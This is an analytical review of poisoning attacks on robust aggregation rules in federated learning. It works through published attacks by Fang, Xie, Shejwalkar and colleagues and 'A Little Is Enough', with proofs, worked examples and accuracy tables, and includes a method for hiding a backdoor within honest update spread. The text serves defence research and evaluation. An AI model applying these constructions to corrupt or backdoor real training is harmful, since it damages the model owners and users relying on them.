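Supporters extend this advantage. If noise is spread over enough parameters for these distances to be nearly constant, the malicious update wins when

a < V × [2(n − f − 2)/(n − 2f − 1) − 1].

For 100 clients with 20 malicious, the bracket is about 1.64, so the malicious update can lie up to about 1.28√V from the honest mean. The distance from the honest mean to an update of zero is the mean's own length, so some reversal is possible if the mean is shorter than 1.28√V. Krum's convergence guarantee for the same federation requires the mean gradient to be about 36 times the noise, so there is a wide range where this attack fails but the guarantee does not apply.

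For a single malicious client the bracket is 1, so Krum can select its update if that update lies nearer the honest mean than a typical honest update does. In a ten-client experiment in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum selected one malicious client's update in 34 of 40 rounds. The attack aimed to plant a backdoor while preserving accuracy, but validation accuracy became extremely low because Krum used only that client's update in those rounds.

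Xie and colleagues proved a related result for an attacker who sends −ε times the honest mean gradient, a scaled reversal instead of an equal shift in every parameter. Their theorem shows that Krum's expected output then has a negative inner product with the true gradient. It makes the following assumptions, where v̄ is the honest mean:

- The number of malicious clients is the largest that Krum allows, so n = 2f + 3.
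- Honest gradients have the same expected value, and each lies within ‖v̄‖ of their mean v̄, where ‖v̄‖ is its length.
- Any two honest gradients are at least β apart, and ε is small enough that ε‖v̄‖ ≤ β.
- The number of honest clients, n − f, exceeds 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

The proof compares the scores of malicious and honest clients when n = 2f + 3. A malicious client's score includes only two honest gradients, each at most (2 + ε)‖v̄‖ away, so the score is at most 2(2 + ε)²‖v̄‖². An honest client's n − f − 2 neighbours, whether honest or malicious, are all at least ε‖v̄‖ away, so its score is at least (n − f − 2)ε²‖v̄‖². With enough clients, the honest score is always higher, so Krum selects −εv̄.

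These conditions are hard to satisfy. A smaller ε makes the distance condition easier to meet but requires more clients. For ε = 1, the theorem requires at least 21 honest clients and 18 malicious ones, and for ε = 0.1 it requires 885 honest ones. In a model with one parameter, no set of honest gradients satisfies all the conditions, because that many gradients cannot all lie within ‖v̄‖ of their mean and still be as far apart as the conditions require.

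Xie and colleagues stress that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and give a one-parameter example in which the attack succeeds without meeting them. Six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, while three malicious clients send −0.1. The malicious score is 0.0244 and the lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1.

They also tested the attack on a convolutional neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, using 25 clients and batches of 50 images. After some initial training, they replaced the gradients of 11 randomly chosen clients in each round with −ε times the mean of the other 14. They ran each experiment ten times and plotted the averages. Krum failed at small values of ε and at 1, but withstood the attack at 10, the largest value tested. With 14 honest clients, the theorem covers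 only values of ε above about 1.4, so it explains none of these failures.

The result also explains an earlier success for Krum. Blanchard and colleagues had tested an attacker that reversed the gradient and multiplied it by a large factor, and Krum resisted it. According to Xie and colleagues, the attacker chose the right direction but made the gradient too long, which put it far from every honest one.

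Xie and colleagues' test is severe because 11 of the 25 clients are malicious, the most that Krum permits. By the estimate above, a reversed gradient can then lie about 3.3 times √V from the honest mean, compared with only about 1.25 times √V if five of the 25 are malicious. Fang and colleagues' experiments, in which a fifth of clients were malicious, are therefore a better guide to what a smaller minority can do.

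### Attacking without seeing honest clients

An attacker with partial knowledge cannot simulate Krum on the real updates because it does not see the honest clients' models. In Fang and colleagues' version, the attacker trains models honestly on its own f clients, guesses the signs from them as before, and uses them as stand-ins for the honest clients' models. It then searches for the largest λ at which Krum would select one malicious model from a pool of that model and the f stand-ins.

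This test is difficult because the simulation includes no other malicious models near the first. If the search reaches 0.00001 without finding a solution, the attacker adds a second copy of the malicious model to the pool and starts again, adding another copy each time until the search succeeds. Fang and colleagues found that adding copies made the attack more effective.

With 20 malicious clients, the first simulation includes one malicious model among 21. The real round has 20 among 100, so a malicious model that Krum selects in the first simulation should usually be easier to get selected in the real round. Five copies among 25 models match the real share of 20%. With more than five copies, selection is easier in the simulation than in the real round, so success in the simulation is weaker evidence that the attack will work.

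In both versions, the malicious clients send slightly different models, because the server could easily spot exact copies. Once the attacker has found λ, it draws the other f − 1 models at random within a distance ε of the first. (This ε is unrelated to the scaling factor in Xie and colleagues' attack.) Fang and colleagues set ε to 0.01, which adds at most 19 × 0.0001 = 0.0019 to the first model's score. Their attack worked over a wide range of values but did more damage when ε was smaller, since Krum is more likely to select a model from a tighter group. If Krum selects one of the other malicious models instead of the first, the effect is nearly the same because the models are so similar. A server that looked for near-duplicates might still notice the group.

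### Damage in Fang and colleagues' tests

The main experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, all taking part in every round. Each client took one gradient step per round on a batch of 32 examples, or 64 for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Training ran for 500 rounds for logistic regression and 2,000 for neural networks. The data were non-IID. With MNIST, for example, the researchers split the clients into ten groups and sent half of each digit's images to the group matching that digit. They attacked in every round and averaged results over 50 runs.

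The other two datasets were CH-MNIST, which contains tissue images from colorectal cancer patients, and a breast cancer dataset with 569 records. For comparison, Fang and colleagues also tested a random attack, which draws each parameter from a bell curve fitted to honest models, and an attack that flips the training labels. The table gives the share of test examples that the final model misclassified under Krum.

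| Dataset and model | No attack | Random | Flipped labels | Krum attack, partial knowledge | Krum attack, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| MNIST, neural network | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| CH-MNIST, neural network | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
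| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Random guessing among ten equally common classes gives an error rate of 0.90, so the attack made the Fashion-MNIST model useless. The Krum attack harmed the breast cancer model least, and flipping labels did almost as much harm there.

The attack did nearly as much damage with partial knowledge as with full knowledge, plausibly because the server loses the whole round when it selects a malicious model, even if the attacker guessed some signs wrong. *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (2023) tested the attack on federated systems that learn to rank search results and found that, under Krum, it did more harm than data poisoning. Across the aggregation rules tested, partial knowledge could also be enough for an effective attack when more clients were malicious.

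The server could not have avoided the damage by stopping at a different round. In one test, Fang and colleagues let the server keep the model with the lowest test error from any round, which gives the defender information it would not normally have. The MNIST neural network's error still rose from 0.10 to 0.69 when the attacker had partial knowledge and to 0.70 when it had full knowledge. The training error kept falling until it levelled off, so a server watching for sudden rises would have seen none.

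Adding malicious clients sometimes reduced the damage. On MNIST, the error rate under Krum fell when the malicious share rose from 5% to 10% for logistic regression, and from 10% to 15% for the neural network. Fang and colleagues suspect that this happens because Krum uses only one model per round. The error rate also fluctuated as the clients' data became less alike.

The size of the reversal matters as much as its direction. When Fang and colleagues used an attack designed for the trimmed mean, which sends extreme values for each parameter, the model's error under Krum stayed at 0.14. Their attack designed for Krum raised it to 0.70 in the same test.

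These 2019 results come from conditions that suit the attacker. Honest updates vary widely because each is one gradient step on a small batch, and non-IID data widen the spread further. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) reports that Fang and colleagues' attacks work on the kind of non-IID data used in the original tests but poorly on IID data and on highly imbalanced non-IID data, and that their solution for Krum is far from optimal. On the Purchase dataset, the paper's own attacks reduced accuracy under Krum 15 and 60 times as much as earlier attacks did. Since accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, the sixtyfold figure implies that an earlier attack reduced it by less than two points.

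Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences and averaged the results. When clients took one local step per round on CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues' attack reduced average accuracy from 74.7% to 53.3% with IID data and from 63.0% to 29.1% with non-IID data. The larger fall with non-IID data is consistent with the role of the spread among honest updates, although the averages include many defences besides Krum.

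### Bulyan and Multi-Krum

Bulyan first runs Krum repeatedly to select updates, so an update designed to be chosen by Krum has a good chance of being selected. Fang and colleagues applied the Krum attack unchanged to Bulyan, using logistic regression on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, a number Bulyan is designed to tolerate. The attack raised Bulyan's error rate from 0.14 to 0.36 with partial knowledge and 0.38 with full knowledge. The corresponding error rates for Krum under attack were 0.72 and 0.80.

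Bulyan's second step probably explains both the protection and its limits. In this test, the server selected 60 updates and then, for each parameter, averaged the 20 values closest to the median. If all 20 malicious updates are selected, they make up a third of the selection and pull each median towards themselves. The second step removes extreme values, but a malicious update that shifts every parameter slightly has no extreme values to remove. The other 40 updates still limit how far the average can move.

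Multi-Krum also dilutes malicious updates with honest ones. With 100 clients, if it averages the 80 best-scoring updates and 20 of them are malicious, the result is three quarters of the average honest update, minus λs/4. To reverse the change to any parameter, the attacker has to make λ more than three times the size of the honest change. A smaller λ only slows training.

Dilution offers less protection when honest updates are few and scattered. In the first nine-client example with λ = 0.515, the six updates with the lowest scores are the three malicious ones and the honest updates −0.6, −0.2 and 0.1, and the six average about −0.37. The malicious updates also affect which honest updates are selected, because honest updates closer to them get lower scores.

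Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Multi-Krum as much more accurate than Krum, but later experiments by Zhang and colleagues found only a modest benefit from averaging under attack. The table gives the test accuracies they measured, in percent, averaged over eight model poisoning attacks, including Fang and colleagues'.

| Dataset | Local training | Client data | Plain average | Krum | Multi-Krum |
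|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One step | IID | 71.2 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| MNIST | One step | Non-IID | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.0 |
| MNIST | Several steps | IID | 75.1 | 72.0 | 65.5 |
| MNIST | Several steps | Non-IID | 56.5 | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | One step | IID | 57.4 | 65.8 | 67.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | One step | Non-IID | 51.1 | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Several steps | IID | 63.5 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Several steps | Non-IID | 56.8 | 57.5 | 71.5 |

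Multi-Krum clearly beat Krum in only one of the eight settings, CIFAR-10 with several local steps and non-IID data. On MNIST, both rules did worse than a plain average in every setting. Because the figures combine eight attacks, they don't show how much of the Krum attack's effect survives averaging. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) used the Krum attack against Multi-Krum as its version of Fang and colleagues' method, though neither the search for λ nor its limit takes the averaging into account. An attacker who optimised against Multi-Krum would have to weigh the size of the reversal against the number of malicious updates the rule selects.

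## Shifting the median and the trimmed mean from outside the honest range

An attacker can reverse Krum's output only by getting the server to select a malicious update. The median and the trimmed mean are vulnerable to a simpler attack, which moves the model against its correct direction even though the server discards every malicious value.

### How discarded values do harm

In the nine-client example, the six honest updates have a mean of 0.3. Suppose the three malicious clients send −0.7, −0.8 and −0.9. The nine values in order are then

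−0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1.3.

The median is the fifth value, −0.2. A trimmed mean that cuts three values from each end removes all the malicious ones, but it also removes 0.4, 0.8 and 1.3, the three values furthest in the honest direction. The mean of the remaining values, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.1, is about −0.23.

The server trims equally from both ends because the malicious values could be at either end. For each malicious value it removes at the bottom, it therefore also removes an honest value at the top. The malicious values' distance from the honest range doesn't matter, so −0.61 works as well as −100. They do have to be below the range, because three values above 1.3 would give a median of 0.8 and a trimmed mean of 0.83, which would speed up training.

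The attack is weaker when honest clients agree. If they send 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, three very low values bring both the median and the trimmed mean down to 0.8. This is below the honest mean of 1.05 but still positive, so the attack slows training without reversing it.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for larger federations. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the honest values of a parameter follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With 20 values cut from each end, the trimmed mean averages the lowest 60 of the 80 honest values, which puts it about 0.42σ below the honest mean. The median falls between the 30th and 31st honest values, about 0.32σ below the honest mean. The attacker can reverse the change to any parameter whose honest change is smaller than the shift. With ten malicious clients and ten values cut from each end, the shift shrinks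 to about 0.21σ for the trimmed mean and 0.14σ for the median.

### A theorem about the median

Xie and colleagues proved a result of this kind for the median, using their criterion that the server's combined gradient should not point against the true gradient on average. Their theorem covers the largest malicious minority possible, n = 2f + 1. It assumes that all honest gradients have the same expected value g and that each parameter's gradient has a variance of at least σ². If every entry of g satisfies

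|gⱼ| < σ/√(n − f − 1),

the attacker can choose gradients that make the inner product of g and the median's expected value negative.

The proof treats each parameter separately. If gⱼ is positive, the attacker sends f values below all the honest ones. These take the first f places in the sorted list of 2f + 1 values, so the median is the smallest honest value. Xie and colleagues then use a 1971 bound on order statistics, which are the values of a sample arranged by size. As they apply it, the smallest honest value is on average at least σ/√(n − f − 1) below gⱼ. If gⱼ is smaller than σ/√(n − f − 1), the median is therefore negative on average. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative gⱼ.

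The step that uses the bound fails for some very skewed distributions. Suppose an honest client's gradient is 0 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01, and 12 of 25 clients are malicious. The mean is 0.01 and σ is about 0.1. The condition holds because σ/√12 is about 0.029. But no honest value is below 0, so the attacker cannot make the median negative. In 88% of rounds, all 13 honest values are 0, so there is no spread to exploit. The argument works if it uses the average spread within a round instead of σ.

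Gradients for a rarely used word might be this skewed. If the gradients are normally distributed, however, the attacker can reverse much larger gradients than the theorem's 0.29σ, because the smallest of 13 such values lies on average 1.67σ below the mean.

### Xie and colleagues' experiment

Xie and colleagues tested the median on the same CIFAR-10 network they used for Krum. In each round, they replaced the gradients of 12 of the 25 clients with −ε times the mean of the other 13. Training failed at ε = 0.1 and at ε = 10. Training stopped making progress at ε = 0, when the malicious clients sent only zeros. The median withstood the attack at ε = −10, when they exaggerated the honest direction.

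The median fails at ε = 0.1 even though the malicious value, a tenth of the honest mean with its sign reversed, usually lies well inside the honest range. An attacker with 12 of 25 clients can control the median from there. If at least one honest value lies below the malicious value and at least one lies above it, the 13th value in order is one of the 12 identical malicious values, so the median equals whatever the attacker sends. This also explains the result at ε = 0, where the attacker's zeros freeze every parameter on which honest clients disagree about the sign. Xie and colleagues offer a different explanation, that small values of ε may increase the variance of training.

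A smaller minority does not have this control. With five malicious clients among 25 and normally distributed gradients, the attacker can push the median only about 0.31σ from the honest mean, compared with 1.67σ with 12 malicious clients. The experiment used the largest number of malicious clients the median can tolerate, so its results are a poor guide to attacks by a fifth of the clients.

### Fang and colleagues' construction

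Fang and colleagues designed an attack for the trimmed mean and used it unchanged against the median. With full knowledge, the attacker works out whether honest training would raise or lower each parameter. If the parameter would rise, the malicious clients send any f numbers below the smallest honest value, and if it would fall, they send f numbers above the largest.

This attack achieves the maximum directed deviation, whereas the attack on Krum only approximates it. Under both rules, lowering one client's value never raises the output, so the output is at its lowest once all the malicious values are below the honest minimum. Both rules also treat each parameter separately, so the attacker can do this for every parameter at once without a search.

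More extreme values would not shift the median or the trimmed mean any further, so the attacker can stay close to the honest extreme to avoid detection. Fang and colleagues draw the malicious values at random between the extreme and a point beyond it by a factor of b, which they set to 2. In the example, the smallest honest value is −0.6, so the malicious values lie between −1.2 and −0.6.

This hides the attack less well than it seems to, because the factor applies to whole models instead of updates. If the parameter's current value were 10 instead of 0, the honest models would range from 9.4 to 11.3, and the attacker would draw values between 4.7 and 9.4. Some malicious clients could move the parameter by as much as 5.3, while no honest client would move it by more than 1.3. The damage would be the same, but a server looking for outliers could easily find the malicious clients.

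An attacker with partial knowledge has to guess the signs and the honest range. It trains its own clients honestly and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter across their models. It then draws values between μ − 4σ and μ − 3σ to push a parameter down, or between μ + 3σ and μ + 4σ to push it up. If the 80 honest values in a federation of 100 follow a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, a value in either interval lies beyond all of them with a probability between 0.898 and 0.998. A much larger shift would be more likely to put the value outside the honest range but would also be easier to detect.

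Suppose the three malicious clients in the example would honestly have sent 0, 0.3 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is about 0.37, so the attacker sends values between about −1.10 and −0.72. All of these are below −0.6, so the attack does as much damage as it would with full knowledge. If the same clients would honestly have sent −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, the attacker guesses the wrong sign and sends values between 0.39 and 0.55. These values lift the median above the honest mean and help training.

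### Damage in their tests

These experiments used the same 100-client set-up as the Krum experiments, and the trimmed mean cut 20 values from each end. The table gives the share of test examples the final model misclassified.

| Dataset and model | Rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge | Flipped labels | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
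| | Median | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, neural network | Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | Median | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | Trimmed mean | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| | Median | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| CH-MNIST, neural network | Trimmed mean | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| | Median | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
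| Breast cancer, neural network | Trimmed mean | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| | Median | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Neither the median nor the trimmed mean is consistently safer. Under attack, each had the higher error in five of the ten comparisons, although the trimmed mean is estimated to shift more in each round when values are normally distributed.

The attack did the most damage on CH-MNIST, a dataset of tissue images. Fang and colleagues suggest that error rates may depend on the dimension of the data, since these images have 4,096 pixels, compared with 784 for MNIST and 30 features for the breast cancer records. The comparison doesn't isolate dimension as the cause, because CH-MNIST was also trained with a different network, ResNet20, and had only 4,000 training images, about 40 per client.

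Except on the breast cancer data, both rules did better than Krum, whose error rate under attack was between 0.72 and 0.91. Fang and colleagues think this is because Krum adopts one client's model, while the other rules combine values from many clients. The possible shifts support this. By the estimate for independent noise, a malicious update that Krum selects can lie up to about 1.28σ per parameter from the honest mean, which is about three times the shift in the trimmed mean and four times the shift in the median.

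A server can limit some of the harm if it can identify its best model. When Fang and colleagues kept the MNIST neural network with the lowest test error from any round, the partial-knowledge attack raised the median's error rate only to 0.11, compared with 0.28 for the final model. The full-knowledge attack still raised it to 0.32. For the trimmed mean, the kept model's error rate was 0.12 under the partial-knowledge attack and 0.18 under the full-knowledge attack.

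The damage grew with the share of malicious clients, and the attacks became effective once that share exceeded 10 to 15%. When Fang and colleagues tested a partial-knowledge attack on logistic regression trained with the median, error rates fell as clients took more local gradient steps per round. They attribute this to local models becoming more accurate and more alike, which leaves the attacker less room to shift the median. Even with ten steps per round, the attack raised the error rate by more than 30% relative to training without an attack.

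### Trimming more values

Fang and colleagues found that their partial-knowledge attack did less damage when the server cut more than f values from each end. They explain that the server is then more likely to remove the malicious values.

That explanation is incomplete, because extra trimming also helps when the server already removes every malicious value. In the nine-client example, cutting four values from each end instead of three removes −0.6 as well as the malicious values, leaving only −0.2. For 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, with normally distributed honest values, cutting 30 values from each end instead of 20 reduces the shift from about 0.42σ to 0.35σ. As the server cuts more, the trimmed mean approaches the median, whose shift is 0.32σ, so trimming can't reduce the shift below that.

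The error rate without an attack also rose slightly as the server trimmed more values, because it was averaging fewer honest ones. Fang and colleagues note that a server may therefore trim as little as it can.

### Using an attack against a different rule

Fang and colleagues measured how well an attack designed for one aggregation rule works against another, using logistic regression on MNIST and an attacker with partial knowledge. The columns show the rule the server used.

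| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Designed for Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Designed for the trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Fang and colleagues say the Krum attack transfers well because it raised error rates by a relative 25% under the trimmed mean and 38% under the median. The absolute rises were only three and five percentage points. Under the median, though, the five-point rise was nearly as large as the one caused by the attack designed for coordinate-wise rules.

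The worked example suggests why. In the Krum attack, three clients send −0.515, which is inside the honest range. The median is still −0.2 because it depends mainly on whether the malicious values fall above or below it. The trimmed mean also depends on how far out those values are, so it becomes about −0.21 instead of −0.23.

The trimmed-mean attack fails against Krum because it makes every parameter extreme. Let V again be the average squared distance of an honest update from the honest mean. If the attacker shifts each parameter by at least three standard deviations, its update lies at a squared distance of at least 9V from that mean, while Krum's limit for 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, is about 1.64V. The same attack is highly effective against a plain average, which discards nothing, as the earlier comparison with poisoned training data showed.

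These differences matter when researchers use the attack to test new defences. *FedGraM* (2025) uses only the trimmed-mean version, on the grounds that attacks designed for one rule transfer to others with minimal loss. Fang and colleagues' results support this for the median but contradict it for Krum. A defence that compares whole updates may therefore look strong just because it can easily detect the trimmed-mean version. Mouri and colleagues match the version to the rule, using the Krum attack against Multi-Krum and the trimmed-mean attack against the trimmed mean, the median and plain averaging.

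### Later measurements

In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the median had higher average accuracy than the trimmed mean in all eight combinations of dataset, local training and client data. Averaged over these combinations and over eight model poisoning attacks, the results were:

| Dataset | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.4% | 58.4% | 59.1% | 72.5% |
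| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 68.8% |

The benchmark uses the version of Fang and colleagues' attack designed for Krum, so these figures don't measure the attack from outside the honest range. They do suggest that the median is a better default than the trimmed mean against a mixture of attacks, which Fang and colleagues' results don't settle.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that Fang and colleagues' attacks do poorly on IID data. The shift estimates predict this, since honest values lie closer together when the data is IID. On IID MNIST data, with 20 of 100 clients malicious, the attack designed for these rules reduced accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points under the trimmed mean and 1.7 under the median. A different attack, in which all malicious clients send the same update and the attacker tunes its length to move the output as far as possible, reduced accuracy by 11.0 points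 under the trimmed mean and 4.4 under the median.

When the attacker has full knowledge, no attack can produce more directed deviation in a single round than Fang and colleagues' construction. The gap therefore suggests that directed deviation in one round is an incomplete measure of harm over a whole training run. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue in *PoisonedFL* that earlier attacks coordinate malicious clients only within each round, so the attacks' effects partly cancel from one round to the next.

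## Hiding within the honest spread when the rule is unknown

Fang and colleagues' attacks require the attacker to know or guess the server's aggregation rule, and a wrong guess can make the attack ineffective. Their trimmed-mean attack, for example, left the error rate under Krum unchanged. But most robust rules discount updates that lie far from the others, whether across the whole update or in individual parameters. An attacker who doesn't know the rule can therefore measure how far honest updates lie from one another and keep its own within that distance.

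### A fixed number of standard deviations

*A Little Is Enough* introduced an attack of this kind for distributed training where all clients draw their data from the same distribution. For each parameter, the attacker computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values it can see. All the malicious clients then send μ + zσ, with the same z for every parameter. An attacker with partial knowledge estimates μ and σ from the values its own clients would have sent honestly.

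The attacker chooses z so that its own value becomes the median. With n clients, f of them malicious, it falls short of a majority by

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If at least s honest values lie beyond the malicious value, the identical malicious values fill the middle of the sorted list. The first version of the paper assumes that honest values follow a normal distribution and takes the largest z for which

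Φ(z) < (n − s)/n,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below μ + zσ.

The paper's example has 24 malicious clients among 50. A majority is 26, so s = 2. The right-hand side is 48/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75.

This value is too high because the formula divides by all 50 clients, but only the 26 honest ones can supply the two values needed. On average, only about one of 26 normally distributed values lies more than 1.75σ above the mean, and two or more lie that far above it for only 28% of parameters. The formula later changed, and a NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* wrote its right-hand side as (n − f − s)/(n − f). In the example, this is 24/26, which gives a z of about 1.43. Two or more honest values then lie beyond the malicious one for about 60% of parameters.

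Overshooting matters because the paper attacks a version of the trimmed mean in which the server averages only the n − 2f values closest to the median, as in Bulyan's second step. The malicious clients want the server to include their values in that average, whereas Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean works even if the server discards them. Overshooting wouldn't matter against an ordinary median, because more extreme values shift it at least as far.

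The formula gives a much smaller z when a smaller share of clients is malicious. For 20 malicious clients among 100, z is 0.50 by the first version and 0.29 by the reviewer's. For two among ten, the values are 0.25 and 0, and an attacker who uses z = 0 just sends the honest mean. *FedSECA* (2024) reports that computing z from the number of clients was ineffective in a cross-silo setting, where a few organisations take part in every round. It instead set z to 1 + δ, based on the damage to a server without defences. *FedGEMS* (2021) kept the first version's formula. Papers that test "A Little Is Enough" may therefore use attacks of quite different strength.

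The original experiments didn't follow the formula either. They used 51 clients, up to 12 of them malicious. With 12 malicious clients, the formula gives z = 0.60 or 0.36, but the paper used z = 1.5 on MNIST, citing the example with 24 malicious clients among 50. The formula comes closest to 1.5 when applied to Bulyan's second step, which receives 27 updates, of which 12 may be malicious. It then allows 1.45 or 1.11.

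### A push that ignores the honest direction

A standard deviation is never negative, so adding zσ to the mean μ pushes every parameter up, whether honest training would raise it or lower it. In the nine-client example, the honest updates have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.63, so with z = 1 the malicious clients send 0.93, which speeds up training. In a large model, the attack would push many parameters the right way and many the wrong way. If the two groups roughly balance, the push is almost at right angles to the honest update, and the malicious update still has a positive inner product with the honest one.

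The attack does harm largely because it repeats the same shift every round. In the earlier example with loss x²/2, a constant shift of −0.5 in the combined gradient holds the model at x = 0.5. At that point, the attack opposes honest training in every round, even though the attacker never estimated the honest direction.

One experiment in *A Little Is Enough* shows that the push doesn't simply reverse training. All 51 clients added zσ to every parameter, and the server averaged the results without any defence. The table gives the best test accuracy during training, in percent.

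| Dataset | z = 0 | z = 0.5 | z = 1 | z = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.6 | 28.4 | 20.9 | 17.5 |

The network still learned to recognise most MNIST digits, although reversed updates from every client should have kept accuracy near the 10% expected from guessing. The attack did more damage on CIFAR-10, which the paper attributes to greater variation among clients' updates on a harder task. More variation means a larger σ, so the same z produces a larger push.

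### Damage from small shifts

On MNIST, with 12 malicious clients among 51 and z = 1.5, Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and then the trimmed mean. Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift to 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36σ. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious and z = 1, accuracy fell by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum.

These falls must be relative, since the network reached only 59.6% accuracy without an attack. A 66% fall leaves accuracy under Krum at about 20%, close to the 20.9% reached when every client sent shifted values, so Krum probably selected a malicious update in nearly every round. Even with 5% of clients malicious, accuracy under Krum fell by a third.

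An attacker can also hide a backdoor within this range. The attacker trains a model to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a small bright square, penalises changes that are large relative to σ, and caps every change at zσ. With z = 0.2 and 24% of clients malicious, at least 99.9% of marked MNIST images received the attacker's label under Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 95%. Under plain averaging, only 36.9% of marked images received that label.

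The reviewers questioned the paper's claim that the attack defeats all existing defences. One pointed to DRACO, which uses redundant gradients and guarantees convergence whatever the Byzantine clients send, though such redundancy is hard to arrange in federated learning, where clients don't share data. The reviewers also questioned the claim that the attacker needs only its own clients' data, because the evaluation didn't say whether the 12 malicious clients had seen anyone else's. Later tests by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr mostly support the second claim. On CIFAR-10 with an AlexNet network, the attack lowered accuracy under median aggregation by 20.7 percentage points with full knowledge of honest updates and by 19.7 without it.

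The original experiments used IID data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) found that skewed data make the attack on the trimmed mean much stronger. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, at two levels of skew.

| Malicious share | Less skewed data | More skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42.4 | 30.2 |
| 20% | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| 30% | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

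### Choosing a direction and a length

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr separated two choices that the earlier attacks had combined. Each malicious client sends

m = b + γp,

where b is the mean of the honest gradients the attacker knows, p is a fixed direction called the perturbation vector, and γ is a positive number. Choosing the best p and γ together is hard because most robust rules aren't differentiable. The attacker therefore fixes p and searches only for γ. They tried three perturbation vectors:

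- The inverse unit vector, −b/‖b‖, points directly against the honest mean and has length 1.
- The inverse sign vector, −sign(b), moves every parameter by the same amount against its honest direction, as Fang and colleagues' Krum attack does.
- The inverse standard deviation vector, −σ, moves each parameter in proportion to how much honest clients disagree about it.

Adding the inverse standard deviation vector to a gradient subtracts σ from it. The server subtracts gradients, so this raises the parameter, as in *A Little Is Enough*. Despite its name, the vector doesn't point against the honest direction.

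None of the three vectors works best in every setting. For CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and Multi-Krum, the inverse standard deviation reduced accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, the inverse sign by 16.3 and the inverse unit vector by 14.2. The inverse unit vector worked best on the Purchase dataset. On MNIST with Krum, the inverse unit vector raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while the inverse sign lowered accuracy by 24.1.

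An attack can help Krum, possibly because Krum depends on a single update. A malicious update close to the mean of many honest ones contains less noise than any one client's update, so Krum can do better by choosing it. *A Little Is Enough* also raised Krum's accuracy on Purchase, from 62.1% to about 80%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to the small noise acting as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

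The attacker can choose among the three vectors by simulating the attack. With 20 malicious clients among 100, it uses their honest data to simulate a federation of 20 honest and four malicious clients, and tries each vector. In experiments, the vector that did the most damage in the simulation also did the most damage in the real federation. If the attacker doesn't know the server's rule, it picks the vector that works best against the largest number of rules. This helps the attacker if the server's rule is among those it simulated, as it was in the experiments.

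Researchers who reuse these attacks may skip this step. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021), for example, uses the inverse standard deviation by default. Testing a defence only against that vector may miss the most damaging version of the attack.

### Searching for the length

The attacker needs a test that accepts or rejects each value of γ. The attacker starts with a large γ, lowers it after each rejection and raises it after each acceptance, halving the step each time until γ barely changes. This search continues towards the largest accepted value, whereas Fang and colleagues stop at the first value Krum accepts.

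The published version of the search has a flaw that keeps γ from ever falling below half its starting value, because the first reduction is a quarter of that value, the next an eighth, and so on. The attacker therefore has to start at less than twice the correct γ or change the procedure.

If the attacker knows the rule, it builds the test around it:

- Against Krum, γ passes if Krum selects the malicious update.
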